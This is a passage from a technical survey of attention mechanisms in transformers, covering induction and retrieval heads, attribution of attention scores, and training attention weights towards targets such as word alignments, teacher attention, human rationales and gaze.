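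Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives the words "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki". Another gives them only 0.08 but adds 1.3. To calculate such contributions, they use the fact that a language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final hidden state with a vector u for that token. The head's direct contribution from position i is therefore

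φᵢ = u · (αᵢ W_OV xᵢ)

Unlike the length of the vector a head writes, φ accounts for the vector's direction. It still leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that researchers have found in attention heads continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the mechanism makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this. In the tokens "Aunt", "Sally", "called", "Aunt", it works as follows:

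1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the hidden state at "Sally" now also records that "Aunt" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, has a query at the second "Aunt" that represents the current token. Its keys represent the token before each position. The query therefore matches the key at "Sally".
3. The induction head's value–output circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next word.

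If the matching key has a score of 5 and the other three have scores of 0, "Sally" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 0.98 of the weight. This score depends on what the earlier head wrote at that position, not on the word "Sally" itself, and a heatmap of the induction head doesn't show that.

If a researcher ablated the earlier head, all four keys would score about 0 and the weight on "Sally" would fall to 0.25, even though the induction head is intact. So if ablating a head removes a behaviour, that head was part of the mechanism, but it may not be the one that does the copying.

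Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared suddenly, at the same time as the induction heads. One-layer models, which have no earlier head to rely on, never showed this sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models did too.

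The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The evidence was only suggestive for small models that also had feed-forward networks, since these can interact with the heads. The paper reports no ablations for its largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for them is mainly correlational.

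In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified transformer on a minimal task to study how induction heads form. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so with twice the context length, emergence would take about four times as long.

### Learning a task from examples

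In-context learning usually means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. They found the function vector heads by patching. For each task, they averaged a head's output over prompts with ten correct input-output pairs. They then shuffled the example outputs so that the prompts no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. They scored each head by how much this raised the model's probability for the correct answer.

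They then used mean ablation on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did. But the two groups were hard to separate, because heads in the top 2% on one score were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. So they repeated the test, each time leaving in place the heads in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot.

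On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads instead mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, so induction may be a step towards the more abstract function vector mechanism.

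Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them, but still better than chance.

A head can also show the right behaviour without being needed. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text, with and without added snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. The snippets reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did the most relative damage to the models trained only on ordinary text, apparently because the snippets had produced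 more copying heads that could replace each other. Attention weights alone would have suggested that the models trained with snippets had the stronger mechanism.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that find a fact in a long prompt. They inserted a short statement, the "needle", into thousands of tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head's largest attention weight fell on a token in the needle and the model generated that same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

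They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45–73% scored zero. When a model was trained further for longer texts or for chat, it used largely the same heads as before.

The score depends only on attention weights and the generated text, so Wu and colleagues tested the heads by masking them. Masking the top 50, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score for finding the needle below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. One needle was the statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park, and with all of them masked, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

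Masking also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to refer back to the problem, and question answering from news articles. It made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. In the unmasked models, made-up answers tended to occur when the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink.

The set of retrieval heads is less fixed than these results suggest. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads passed at a typical token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads that passed at either of two consecutive tokens passed at both.

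Lin and colleagues then masked the heads that were active at each step and generated the token again. This did far more damage than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list of the best retrieval heads. Some heads from the list became active in response, but not enough to make up for the loss, and masking 20 of the active heads reduced accuracy to zero. The comparison favours the heads chosen at each step, though, because they were chosen after seeing which token the model would produce. The masked heads were therefore always the ones that point at that token, while the fixed list was the same for every step.

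The choice of detector also affects which heads are identified as retrieval heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two detectors, one based on the position with the largest weight and the other on the attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. In a Qwen model, only 22% of the heads picked by either detector were picked by both. Masking heads that the first detector picked still made recall collapse. A successful ablation therefore shows that the chosen heads matter as a group, but it doesn't show that the detector found every retrieval head.

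### Retrieval without copying

The copying score misses heads that find a relevant passage but contribute a word that isn't in it, and heads that find the passage before the answer begins. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) therefore drops the requirement that the words match. Its replacement score, as *DySCO* (2026) explains, adds up the attention weight from the question's tokens to the document containing the answer. Researchers typically keep the highest-scoring 1–2% of heads.

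This score still measures only where a head attends. Gema and colleagues instead sum φ, the direct contribution to the answer's score, over the needle's positions, then subtract the contribution expected from an equally long stretch of other text. They tested the method on questions that require understanding the needle, and measured word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. To ablate a head, they replace its query with its average query, so the head keeps its value–output circuit but no longer attends according to the question.

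| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | Overlap with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest copying scores | 0.292 |
| 50 with the most attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| 50 with the highest contributions | 0.000 |

Simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed near their normal levels. To check whether removing any heads that raise the answer's score would lower that score, the researchers also removed heads that contributed strongly to the answer from text outside the needle, and performance hardly changed.

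Adding the value–output circuit did not help for every model. The attention-only version was about as good for two of the six models and better for Gemma-3-27B. Removing the 20 heads it ranked highest in that model lowered the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the contribution method. The ranking of individual heads is also uncertain. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the selected heads as important as a group and don't claim that each one is essential.

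### Why a head attends to a position

Ablation can establish that a head matters without explaining why it attended to one word and not another. Kamath and colleagues address this by breaking down the attention score. They first train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each hidden state as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that researchers label by looking at texts in which it is active, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If the features at the query position have activations aₘ and directions fₘ, and those at the key position have bₙ and gₙ, the score becomes

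score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ) + terms for biases and for what the features miss

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features, and it can be negative. If four pairs contribute 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, the score is 4, and the first pair contributes the most.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if the text has mentioned Aunt Sally. The induction heads involved attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name, because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". This is more specific than matching a token with an earlier copy of itself. When researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature only from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

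They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries shifted attention from one group to the other and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. They found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

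These interventions are stronger evidence than a list of matching features, because they change the proposed cause and produce the predicted effect. But the method explains attention scores and not attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for those competing influences by hand. The features also miss part of each hidden state. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers found that the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not fully trace how the model had computed it. Each account also comes from a few chosen prompts.

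### One head with several jobs

A head's role on one prompt may be a small part of what it does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for examining heads across many texts, to find an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three apparently unrelated functions. It helps measure the length of a line, connects the pieces of long words, and connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Ablating this head would damage all three functions, so a test on only one of them would give a misleading picture of what the head does. Neither the heatmaps nor the features had revealed that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way.

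Another head attends to places that don't belong with the rest. In a test of 185 sentences, each claimed that five cities were in a country when one was not. In 98% of them, the head gave more weight from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The same head was much harder to understand in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added features about Zambia at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The heatmap alone would have shown the strong link between "Ivory" and "a", but not the reason for it.

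Because heads can combine several functions, some researchers replace an attention layer with a larger set of simpler units, only a few of which are active at once. In one such method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, each unit writes in a single direction, and the method learns new query–key circuits instead of keeping the original ones. Luger and colleagues point out that limiting each unit to one direction splits some behaviours that belong together. For example, copying arbitrary words requires many directions, so one copying head becomes many units. The query–key circuits also remain complicated. An explanation of the replacement applies to the original model only if both compute their results in the same way.

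Another option is to train the language model itself with sparse attention, so that each query attends to only a few positions. This would leave fewer connections to trace, but each one would still need an explanation. For example, the link from "Ivory" to "a" already had 87% of the weight, but the words alone could not explain it.

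## How attention is trained towards an external target

In ordinary training, an attention layer learns to assign whatever weights help the network with its task. Attention supervision also gives the layer a target for how to divide its weight on each training example, and penalizes it for departing from that target. Once trained, the model computes its attention weights without targets.

Most researchers supervise attention to make a model more accurate, or less dependent on misleading patterns in its training data. Some also claim that the trained attention weights explain the model's predictions. That claim needs separate evidence, because a model's attention can match the target while its predictions still rely on other information.

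### The objective and its gradient

The training loss is

L = L_task + λ D(t, α)

L_task is the ordinary loss, α is the set of weights the model gives for one query, and t is the target, which also sums to 1. D measures the distance between α and t, and λ sets how much this distance counts.

The most common choice for D is KL divergence with the target first. Since ln αᵢ = eᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), it can be written in terms of the attention scores:

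KL(t‖α) = Σ tᵢ ln tᵢ − Σ tᵢ eᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The first term is constant. The derivative of the last term with respect to eᵢ is the softmax weight αᵢ, so

∂KL/∂eᵢ = αᵢ − tᵢ

Training moves each score against its gradient, so a score rises if the model's attention weight is below the target and falls if it is above. A classifier trained on labels has the same gradient, with classes in place of positions.

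Suppose the target for the three-token example is (0.5, 0, 0.5). One step of size 1 on this loss alone gives:

| Token | Score | Weight | Target | Gradient | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 1.835 | 0.633 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.215 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | −0.410 | 0.410 | 0.152 |

The divergence falls from about 0.715 to about 0.477. It cannot reach zero because no finite score gives the second token a weight of exactly 0.

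The task loss also has a gradient for each score. If the scores could take any values, training would settle where the two gradients cancel:

αᵢ = tᵢ − (1/λ) ∂L_task/∂eᵢ

The weights therefore usually don't fully match the target, though a larger λ brings them closer. In a real network, the scores come from shared parameters, so the weights match the target even less closely.

The gradient of D passes through the scores to the layer's query and key matrices and to earlier layers, but it doesn't reach the layer's own value matrix. Supervision therefore trains where the layer attends but doesn't directly train what the layer passes on from those positions.

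### Word alignments and syntax

In translation, the obvious target for attention was the word alignments that statistical programs such as GIZA++ already produced. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, trained a Chinese-to-English system's attention weights to match such alignments. The system's translations improved, and the alignment error rate of its attention fell from 50.6% to 43.3%, compared with 30.6% for GIZA++. Some gap was to be expected, since a word aligner uses both complete sentences, while the decoder has to compute its weights before it produces the next word. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, also reported better alignments and translations from Chinese to English.

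In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) trained one head of a transformer to attend from each word to its syntactic parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", the parent of "dog" is "barked". The other heads had no attention target. The transformer's task was to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. Its F1 was 2.5 points above the previous best system on news text and more than 3.5 points above it on text from another domain. These comparisons are with other systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the supervision.

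Strubell and colleagues also improved the results by replacing this head's weights with the output of a better parser, without retraining the model. This is fairly direct evidence that the rest of the model had learned to use the weights as a parse, as intended.

### Targets that programs supply

People can supply targets too, by marking the words that justify a label or by having an eye tracker record where they look. Both kinds of target are expensive to collect on a large scale, so in much recent work programs produce the targets instead.

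The target can come from another model's attention. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, a student model generates a solution to a mathematics problem, and a teacher model then processes the same text. The teacher is a frozen copy of the initial student, but its input also includes a verified solution. An existing method trains the student to match only the teacher's next-token probabilities, while the new method also trains it to match the teacher's attention weights. Some of the teacher's attention falls on the verified solution, which isn't in the student's input, so the method drops those weights and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the teacher gives 0.6 to the verified solution and 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 to three tokens in the student's input, the target for those tokens is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125).

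Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval*, used a large model's attention to train a smaller system that searches images of document pages. The usual training data record which page answers a query but not which part of the page, so they gave the query and the page to a vision-language model and recorded the attention weight from the query's tokens to each patch of the page. They used these weights to train the smaller system's similarity map rather than its attention. The map holds the average dot product between each patch's vector and the vectors of the query's tokens. The objective has the same form as in attention supervision, so the same choices arise.

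In sign language translation, the relevant parts of the image, the face and hands, are known in advance. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, found that a model trained in the ordinary way gave much of its visual attention to clothing and background. They used a program that detects faces and hands to build a mask of these regions for each video frame, and trained the model's attention towards them.

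Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, showed an assistant language model a few handwritten examples, then asked it to mark which words determine which others. For example, if a problem mentions 20 bald, 15 harpy and 30 crowned eagles, the total of 65 depends on those three numbers. Because a language model predicts each token from the position before it, Han and colleagues moved the target up by one row. Without this shift, they would have supervised the wrong query. A similar off-by-one error probably affected early readings of translation heatmaps.

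*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2026) trains attention to favor the words whose deletion most shifts the model's representation of the text. The method measures these shifts by deleting words and uses no prepared target.

### Choosing the distance

KL divergence behaves quite differently if the model's weights come first. The gradient is then

∂KL(α‖t)/∂eᵢ = αᵢ (ln(αᵢ/tᵢ) − KL(α‖t))

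The factor αᵢ makes the gradient small wherever the model's weight is small. Suppose a layer gives two positions weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and the target is 0.5 for each. The gradient for the second position is −0.499 if the target comes first in the divergence, but only −0.007 if the model's weights come first. With the model's weights first, the layer would therefore be slow to start attending to a position it had ignored. That order also can't be used with hard targets such as (0.5, 0, 0.5), because the zero makes the divergence infinite.

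Hu and colleagues put the model's weights first and used soft targets. They divided each frame into 64 cells, gave each cell a value m between 0 and 1 for how much of it the mask covers, and applied the softmax to m/T. A lower temperature T makes the target sharper. If the mask fully covers 10 cells and none of the other 54, those 10 together get 96% of the target weight at T = 0.2, 58% at T = 0.5 and 33% at T = 1. Translation was best at T = 0.5 and nearly as good at 0.2. Above 0.7, the score fell back towards that of the model without attention supervision.

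A simpler loss, the total attention weight on the background, lowered translation quality from 8.06 to 7.81 BLEU, whereas the KL loss raised it to 8.69. With the simpler loss, the supervised layers put their weight on a few foreground cells and passed on little from the rest of the face and hands. The loss does not penalize this concentration, because it is zero for any division of the weight within the foreground. Its gradient also increases the concentration. If B is the weight on the background and αᵢ is the weight on foreground position i, the gradient with respect to that position's pre-softmax score is −αᵢB, so the scores of the positions with the most weight rise fastest.

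Suppose the second token in the three-token example is background. The gradients are −0.163, 0.185 and −0.022, so a gradient descent step raises the first token's score about seven times as much as the third's. The KL loss with a target of (0.5, 0, 0.5) instead lowers the first token's score and raises the third's.

Cui and colleagues got their worst results with KL divergence and their best with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. A loss that only separated the most attended patches from the rest was sensitive to how many patches counted as most attended. They suggest that KL divergence forces the system to fit irrelevant patches as well as relevant ones. A simpler reason may be that their formula applies a softmax to the teacher's attention weights, which are already small because they are spread over hundreds of patches. Weights of 0.05 and 0.0005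 differ by a factor of 100, but after the softmax they differ by only 5%. Unless the code rescales the weights first, the target is almost uniform, and the poor result is not good evidence against KL divergence in general.

In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, average accuracy was 32.9% with Jensen–Shannon divergence, 32.4% with KL divergence when the student's weights came first, and 31.7% when the teacher's came first. The differences are small and come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters.

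Han and colleagues didn't specify exact weights. They compared C, the average weight on the marked words, with N, the average weight on the others, and penalized the model only if the ratio was below a threshold c:

loss = max(0, c − C/N)

With the first and third tokens marked in the three-token example, C is 0.378, N is 0.245 and the ratio C/N is 1.54. In one set of tests, Han and colleagues used thresholds of only 0.05 to 0.3, so a marked word could have much less weight than the average for the others. Attention sinks probably inflate that average, so these thresholds are stricter than they seem. Higher thresholds generally helped in this range, but in tests on another model, too high a threshold reduced accuracy, which Han and colleagues attribute to a conflict with what the model had learned before.

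### A reward in place of a target

Liu's method treats the attention weights as probabilities of choosing each word for deletion. The reward for a deletion is how far it moves a vector that represents the text for the task, minus a penalty if the task loss rises. Training then increases the weights of words whose deletion earned a high reward. If Bᵢ is the shift caused by deleting word i, and the shifts from different words roughly add up, the expected reward before the penalty is proportional to

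Σᵢ αᵢ Bᵢ

Maximizing this sum puts all the weight on the word with the largest B, rather than producing weights proportional to B, which Liu describes as the implicit target. If B is (3, 2, 1), putting all the weight on the first word gives 3, while the proportional weights 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167 give 2.33. The penalty partly counteracts this push towards a single word, since deleting a decisive word will usually raise the task loss, but nothing in the formula makes the penalty and the reward for sensitivity balance at weights proportional to B.

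The method also works poorly when evidence is repeated, as Liu acknowledges. If several words support the same class, deleting a few of them barely changes the output, so none of them receives much reward. Leave-one-out importance has the same weakness.

### Which layers and heads to supervise

The best layer to supervise differs between studies. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, supervising only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 34.0%, compared with 32.5% for the last two layers and 31.0% for the last three. The paper attributes this to the last layer's closer connection to the next token. Hu and colleagues got the best results from layers 13 and 16, in the middle of their model, and little or no improvement from early or final layers. The results may differ because information from the video has to leave the image positions before the last layers can use it to choose a word.

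Most of these methods average the weights over heads before comparing them with the target. This is convenient because nobody knows in advance which head should match the target, but it constrains each head only weakly. If one head gives two tokens weights of (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), their average matches a target of (0.5, 0.5) perfectly, although neither head does. Han and colleagues average over every head in every layer, so changes in a few heads can bring the average close to the target while the others barely change.

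Averaging attention over heads can also lower accuracy. Liu tested this on news classification with RoBERTa-base, a transformer encoder from 2019. Accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary training, 80.1% when the method used a plain average over heads, and 84.8% when it gave more influence to heads whose attention was concentrated on few words.

### How strong the pull should be

Performance tends to rise and then fall as λ, the weight on the attention loss, increases. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, average accuracy was 29.1% without attention supervision, 33.8% with λ = 0.25, 34.0% with 0.5, 32.9% with 1 and 31.8% with 2. Cui and colleagues scored the relevance of the top-ranked page from 0 to 100. The score was 54.8 without the attention loss, 58.7 with λ = 0.05, 61.8 with 0.1 and 56.7 with 0.5. The λ values can't be compared between the studies because the losses have different scales.

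A large λ can do harm because the target contains errors and matching it competes with the task. A word aligner makes mistakes, and a teacher's attention includes weight that has little to do with the answer. One response is to reduce λ over time. Han and colleagues divided it by about 2.7 with each pass through the data. In one model, this barely raised average accuracy over four datasets, to 64.0% from 63.7% with a constant λ of 1.

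Both sweeps of λ used the same benchmarks as the main results, so the figures for the best settings are probably slightly too favorable. However, the benefit of using some attention supervision is much larger than the differences between nearby settings.

### The cost of keeping the weights

Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, compute a layer's output in small blocks and never store the full table of attention weights. A loss on the weights requires that table. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one head has about 67 million weights. At two bytes each, a layer with 32 heads would need 4.3 gigabytes for a single text, and training also has to compute gradients for them. Supervising one layer takes much less memory than supervising all of them.

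In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, adding the attention loss increased the time needed to update the student from 0.07 to 0.12 milliseconds per token, but shortened the whole run from 8.0 to 5.3 hours. Without attention supervision, the student's solutions grew longer and longer, and it generated 59.7 million tokens during training instead of 15.6 million. Other uses of attention supervision may not save time, because the saving here depends on this fault in the baseline method.

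### Whether the gains come from the target

An extra loss on the attention weights might help even with a meaningless target, because it restrains training. Hu and colleagues tested this in a second stage, where they trained the model to give more weight to frames at peaks of motion. The BLEU score was 9.28 without this loss, 9.45 with the real peaks and 9.21 with the same number of peaks at random positions. The choice of target therefore seems to matter, though the gain is small. They chose which layers to supervise in this stage using an analysis that included the test videos, which weakens the result somewhat.

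In a study of document retrieval, Cui and colleagues had people mark the relevant regions on 250 pages and compared several ways of reading the teacher's attention. The weights from the query's tokens covered these regions best and also produced the best retrieval score, 61.8. The weights from the last token of the prompt produced 57.1 with the same teacher and 60.4 with a teacher about ten times as large, so the choice of tokens mattered more than the size of the teacher. On an easier benchmark, where queries mostly repeat words from the page, even the best target raised the score only from 83.3 to 83.8.

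For the mathematics student, the cause is less clear. Its attention was already very close to the teacher's, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0055 over the first 20 steps and 0.0029 over the last 20, out of a maximum of 0.693. Because the teacher never changes, matching its attention also keeps the student near its starting point, which alone could help. In a model with 4 billion parameters, training on next-token probabilities lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 42.4%, while training on both these probabilities and attention raised it to 50.8%. Staying near the starting point can't explain the whole gain, because the final student was more accurate than the starting version. Repeating the experiment with a teacher that doesn't see the solution would show how much the solution contributes.

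Han and colleagues built a dataset to test whether causal targets prevent shortcuts. A model predicts cancer risk from a list of attributes. In the training data, clothing size always goes up and down with body weight, which affects the risk, but in the hardest tests this connection is gone. They report that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on these tests rose from 64.5% to 90.5%. The results for all three sizes of training set put this in context:

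| Training set | Ordinary training | With causal targets |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.25% | 89.00% |
| Medium | 64.50% | 90.50% |
| Large | 88.25% | 89.25% |

The largest gain came with the medium training set, and much of it was due to the ordinary model's unusually poor result there. With the other two training sets, the improvement was 1 to 3 points. But two smaller models mostly gained more, and the targets helped in nearly every comparison. On mathematics and reasoning problems, which had no deliberately added shortcut, the average gain was 1.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and training method.

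The evidence for sensitivity as a signal is harder to assess. In Liu's experiments with RoBERTa, deleting words without updating the attention parameters raised accuracy on news classification only from 83.1% to 83.3%, while the full method reached 84.8%. But the full method also updates the value and output matrices and includes a classification loss, so the improvement may not come from better attention weights. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a gain of up to 15.8% for Llama3-8B, but the largest gain in the results for that model is 12.6 points, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points on the dataset for which the text reports the 15.8% gain. The full method's accuracy with RoBERTa on the same news dataset is 92.1% in one table and 84.8% in another.

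### Does training the weights make them an explanation?

In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) makes a much stronger claim for shaping attention during training. He argues that if a model learns to attend to particular blocks of text, "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism".

The experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, on a book about artificial superintelligence. A program first divided the text into blocks of 2 to 10 tokens, starting a new block where neighboring tokens had dissimilar vectors. The training loss then included a penalty for attention between blocks:

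penalty = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ d(block of i, block of j)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight from token i to token j, and d is 0 within a block and grows with the distance between blocks. Unlike the targets above, this penalty doesn't specify which words matter. In the version Diederich recommends, the penalty's strength in layer ℓ, counting from 0, is (ℓ/11)⁵, so it is close to zero in the first half of the network and reaches 1 in the last layer.

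The table compares this version to using no penalty and to using the full-strength penalty in every layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Entropy is higher when attention is more spread out.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Share of attention that follows the blocks | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 | 2.42 |
| Rising towards the last layer | 7.87 | 0.194 | 2.43 |
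| Full strength in every layer | 9.27 | 0.509 | 2.31 |

The recommended version predicts text almost as well as the ordinary model, but its attention is not very different. Less than a fifth of its attention follows the blocks, and it is no more concentrated than the ordinary model's. Diederich takes the low share as a sign of useful flexibility. Such flexibility may help prediction, but the low share is hard to reconcile with the claim that the penalty guarantees block-structured attention in the layers that make the decision.

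The paper's example also fits the claim badly. In a sentence about a neural network that finds suspicious activity in a brain scan, the share that follows the blocks is 0.62 in the first layer, which has no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, which has the strongest penalty. Diederich notes that individual sentences vary a lot.

In the last layer of the same example, the final full stop gives 58.4% of its weight to the first block, "The neural network". Diederich concludes that the model bases its decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. But this block contains the first token of the text, which is the usual attention sink in GPT-2, so the weight may contribute almost nothing to the output. The block is also the furthest away, so the penalty should discourage attention to it most.

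Diederich argues that attention is faithful because it contributes directly to the hidden states and therefore to the prediction. This is true of every attention layer, including those in the classifiers that started the dispute, and it does not resolve the usual problems of short value vectors and mixed hidden states. The early layers in Diederich's model have almost no penalty, so they can mix information across blocks before the last layer attends to any of them.

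Training attention weights towards a target can even make them a worse guide to which information a model uses. Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to give little attention to gendered words. The classifiers did so but still used those words. This can happen because the penalty applies to the attention weights, which a model can change without changing which information it relies on.

None of Diederich's measures tests whether the attended blocks affect the output. He acknowledges that the method's interpretability still needs validation and proposes that experts judge whether the attention patterns reveal meaningful reasoning, which would measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, one could remove the most attended block in the last layer, then a less attended one, and compare the changes in the prediction with those in a model trained without the penalty. The syntax head of Strubell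 and colleagues passed a test of this general kind: replacing its weights with a better parse improved the model's output.

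## Human rationales and gaze as training targets

Training attention on human rationales or gaze might raise a model's accuracy or make its attention more plausible or more faithful. None of these outcomes guarantees another, so each needs its own test.

### From marks and fixations to a target

Attention weights sum to 1, so researchers first have to convert the marked words into target weights that also sum to 1. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, divided the weight equally among the marked words. Their model reads a sentence and predicts the sentiment of one person or thing in it towards another. In "I respect my collaborator", the rationale is "respect", so that word has a target of 1 and the others have 0. In a four-word rationale, each word would have a target of 0.25. Many pairs have no sentiment between them and therefore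 no rationale, so their target gives every word in the sentence the same weight.

The amount of gaze varies from word to word. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, set each word's target to its share of the total time a programmer spent looking at the code. If a programmer looks at only three words, for 300, 150 and 50 milliseconds, the words' targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

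Su and McMillan wanted to predict gaze itself, not use it to improve a model's answers. They report correlations with real gaze that are 16% to 467% higher than an earlier method's on three sets of recordings. But the model's input includes the words that people looked at, so it mainly has to predict how long they looked rather than where. They also supervised only the higher-numbered heads of the last layer, citing evidence that deeper heads are more like human attention. But heads within a layer run in parallel, so a higher number doesn't make a head deeper.

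For images, researchers turn fixations, the points where the eyes rest, into a map. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) pooled the fixations of everyone who answered a question, blurred each one over about one degree of the visual field, and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. To use such a map as an attention target, one would average it over each region the model can attend to, then divide each average by their sum.

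A gaze map can also replace learned weights. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Neural Attention Models for Video Captioning by Human Gaze Data*, trained one network to predict where people look in film clips, then used its maps as the spatial attention weights of a network that writes captions. They report better captions, even on a dataset with no gaze recordings. Mixing some equal weighting into the maps helped, because a sharply focused map could leave out relevant parts of the scene.

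### Why a rationale is not the ideal attention

*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons not to train attention to copy rationales directly. A rationale only separates relevant words from irrelevant ones, while attention can give some relevant words more weight than others. Annotators disagree about which words to mark. They also mark words without regard to the model's architecture, although the most useful attention weights depend on what the model's hidden states contain.

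They tested this on reviews of beers and hotels, with 200 labeled examples for each aspect, such as a beer's aroma or a hotel's location. As an upper limit, they trained a model on a much larger labeled dataset and used its attention as the target for a model with only the 200 examples. They called this oracle attention. It worked better than human rationales, so they built a system that converts rationales into something closer to it:

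1. A classifier learns to predict ratings for other aspects or products, for which there are tens of thousands of labeled reviews. Its attention weights serve as examples of good attention.
2. A program marks rationales in those same reviews by choosing short excerpts that are enough to predict the rating.
3. A second network learns to convert the marks into the classifier's attention weights. Its input is the text, the marks, and how often each word appears in rationales for that task.
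4. People mark rationales in the 200 new reviews, and the second network converts these into attention targets for the final classifier.

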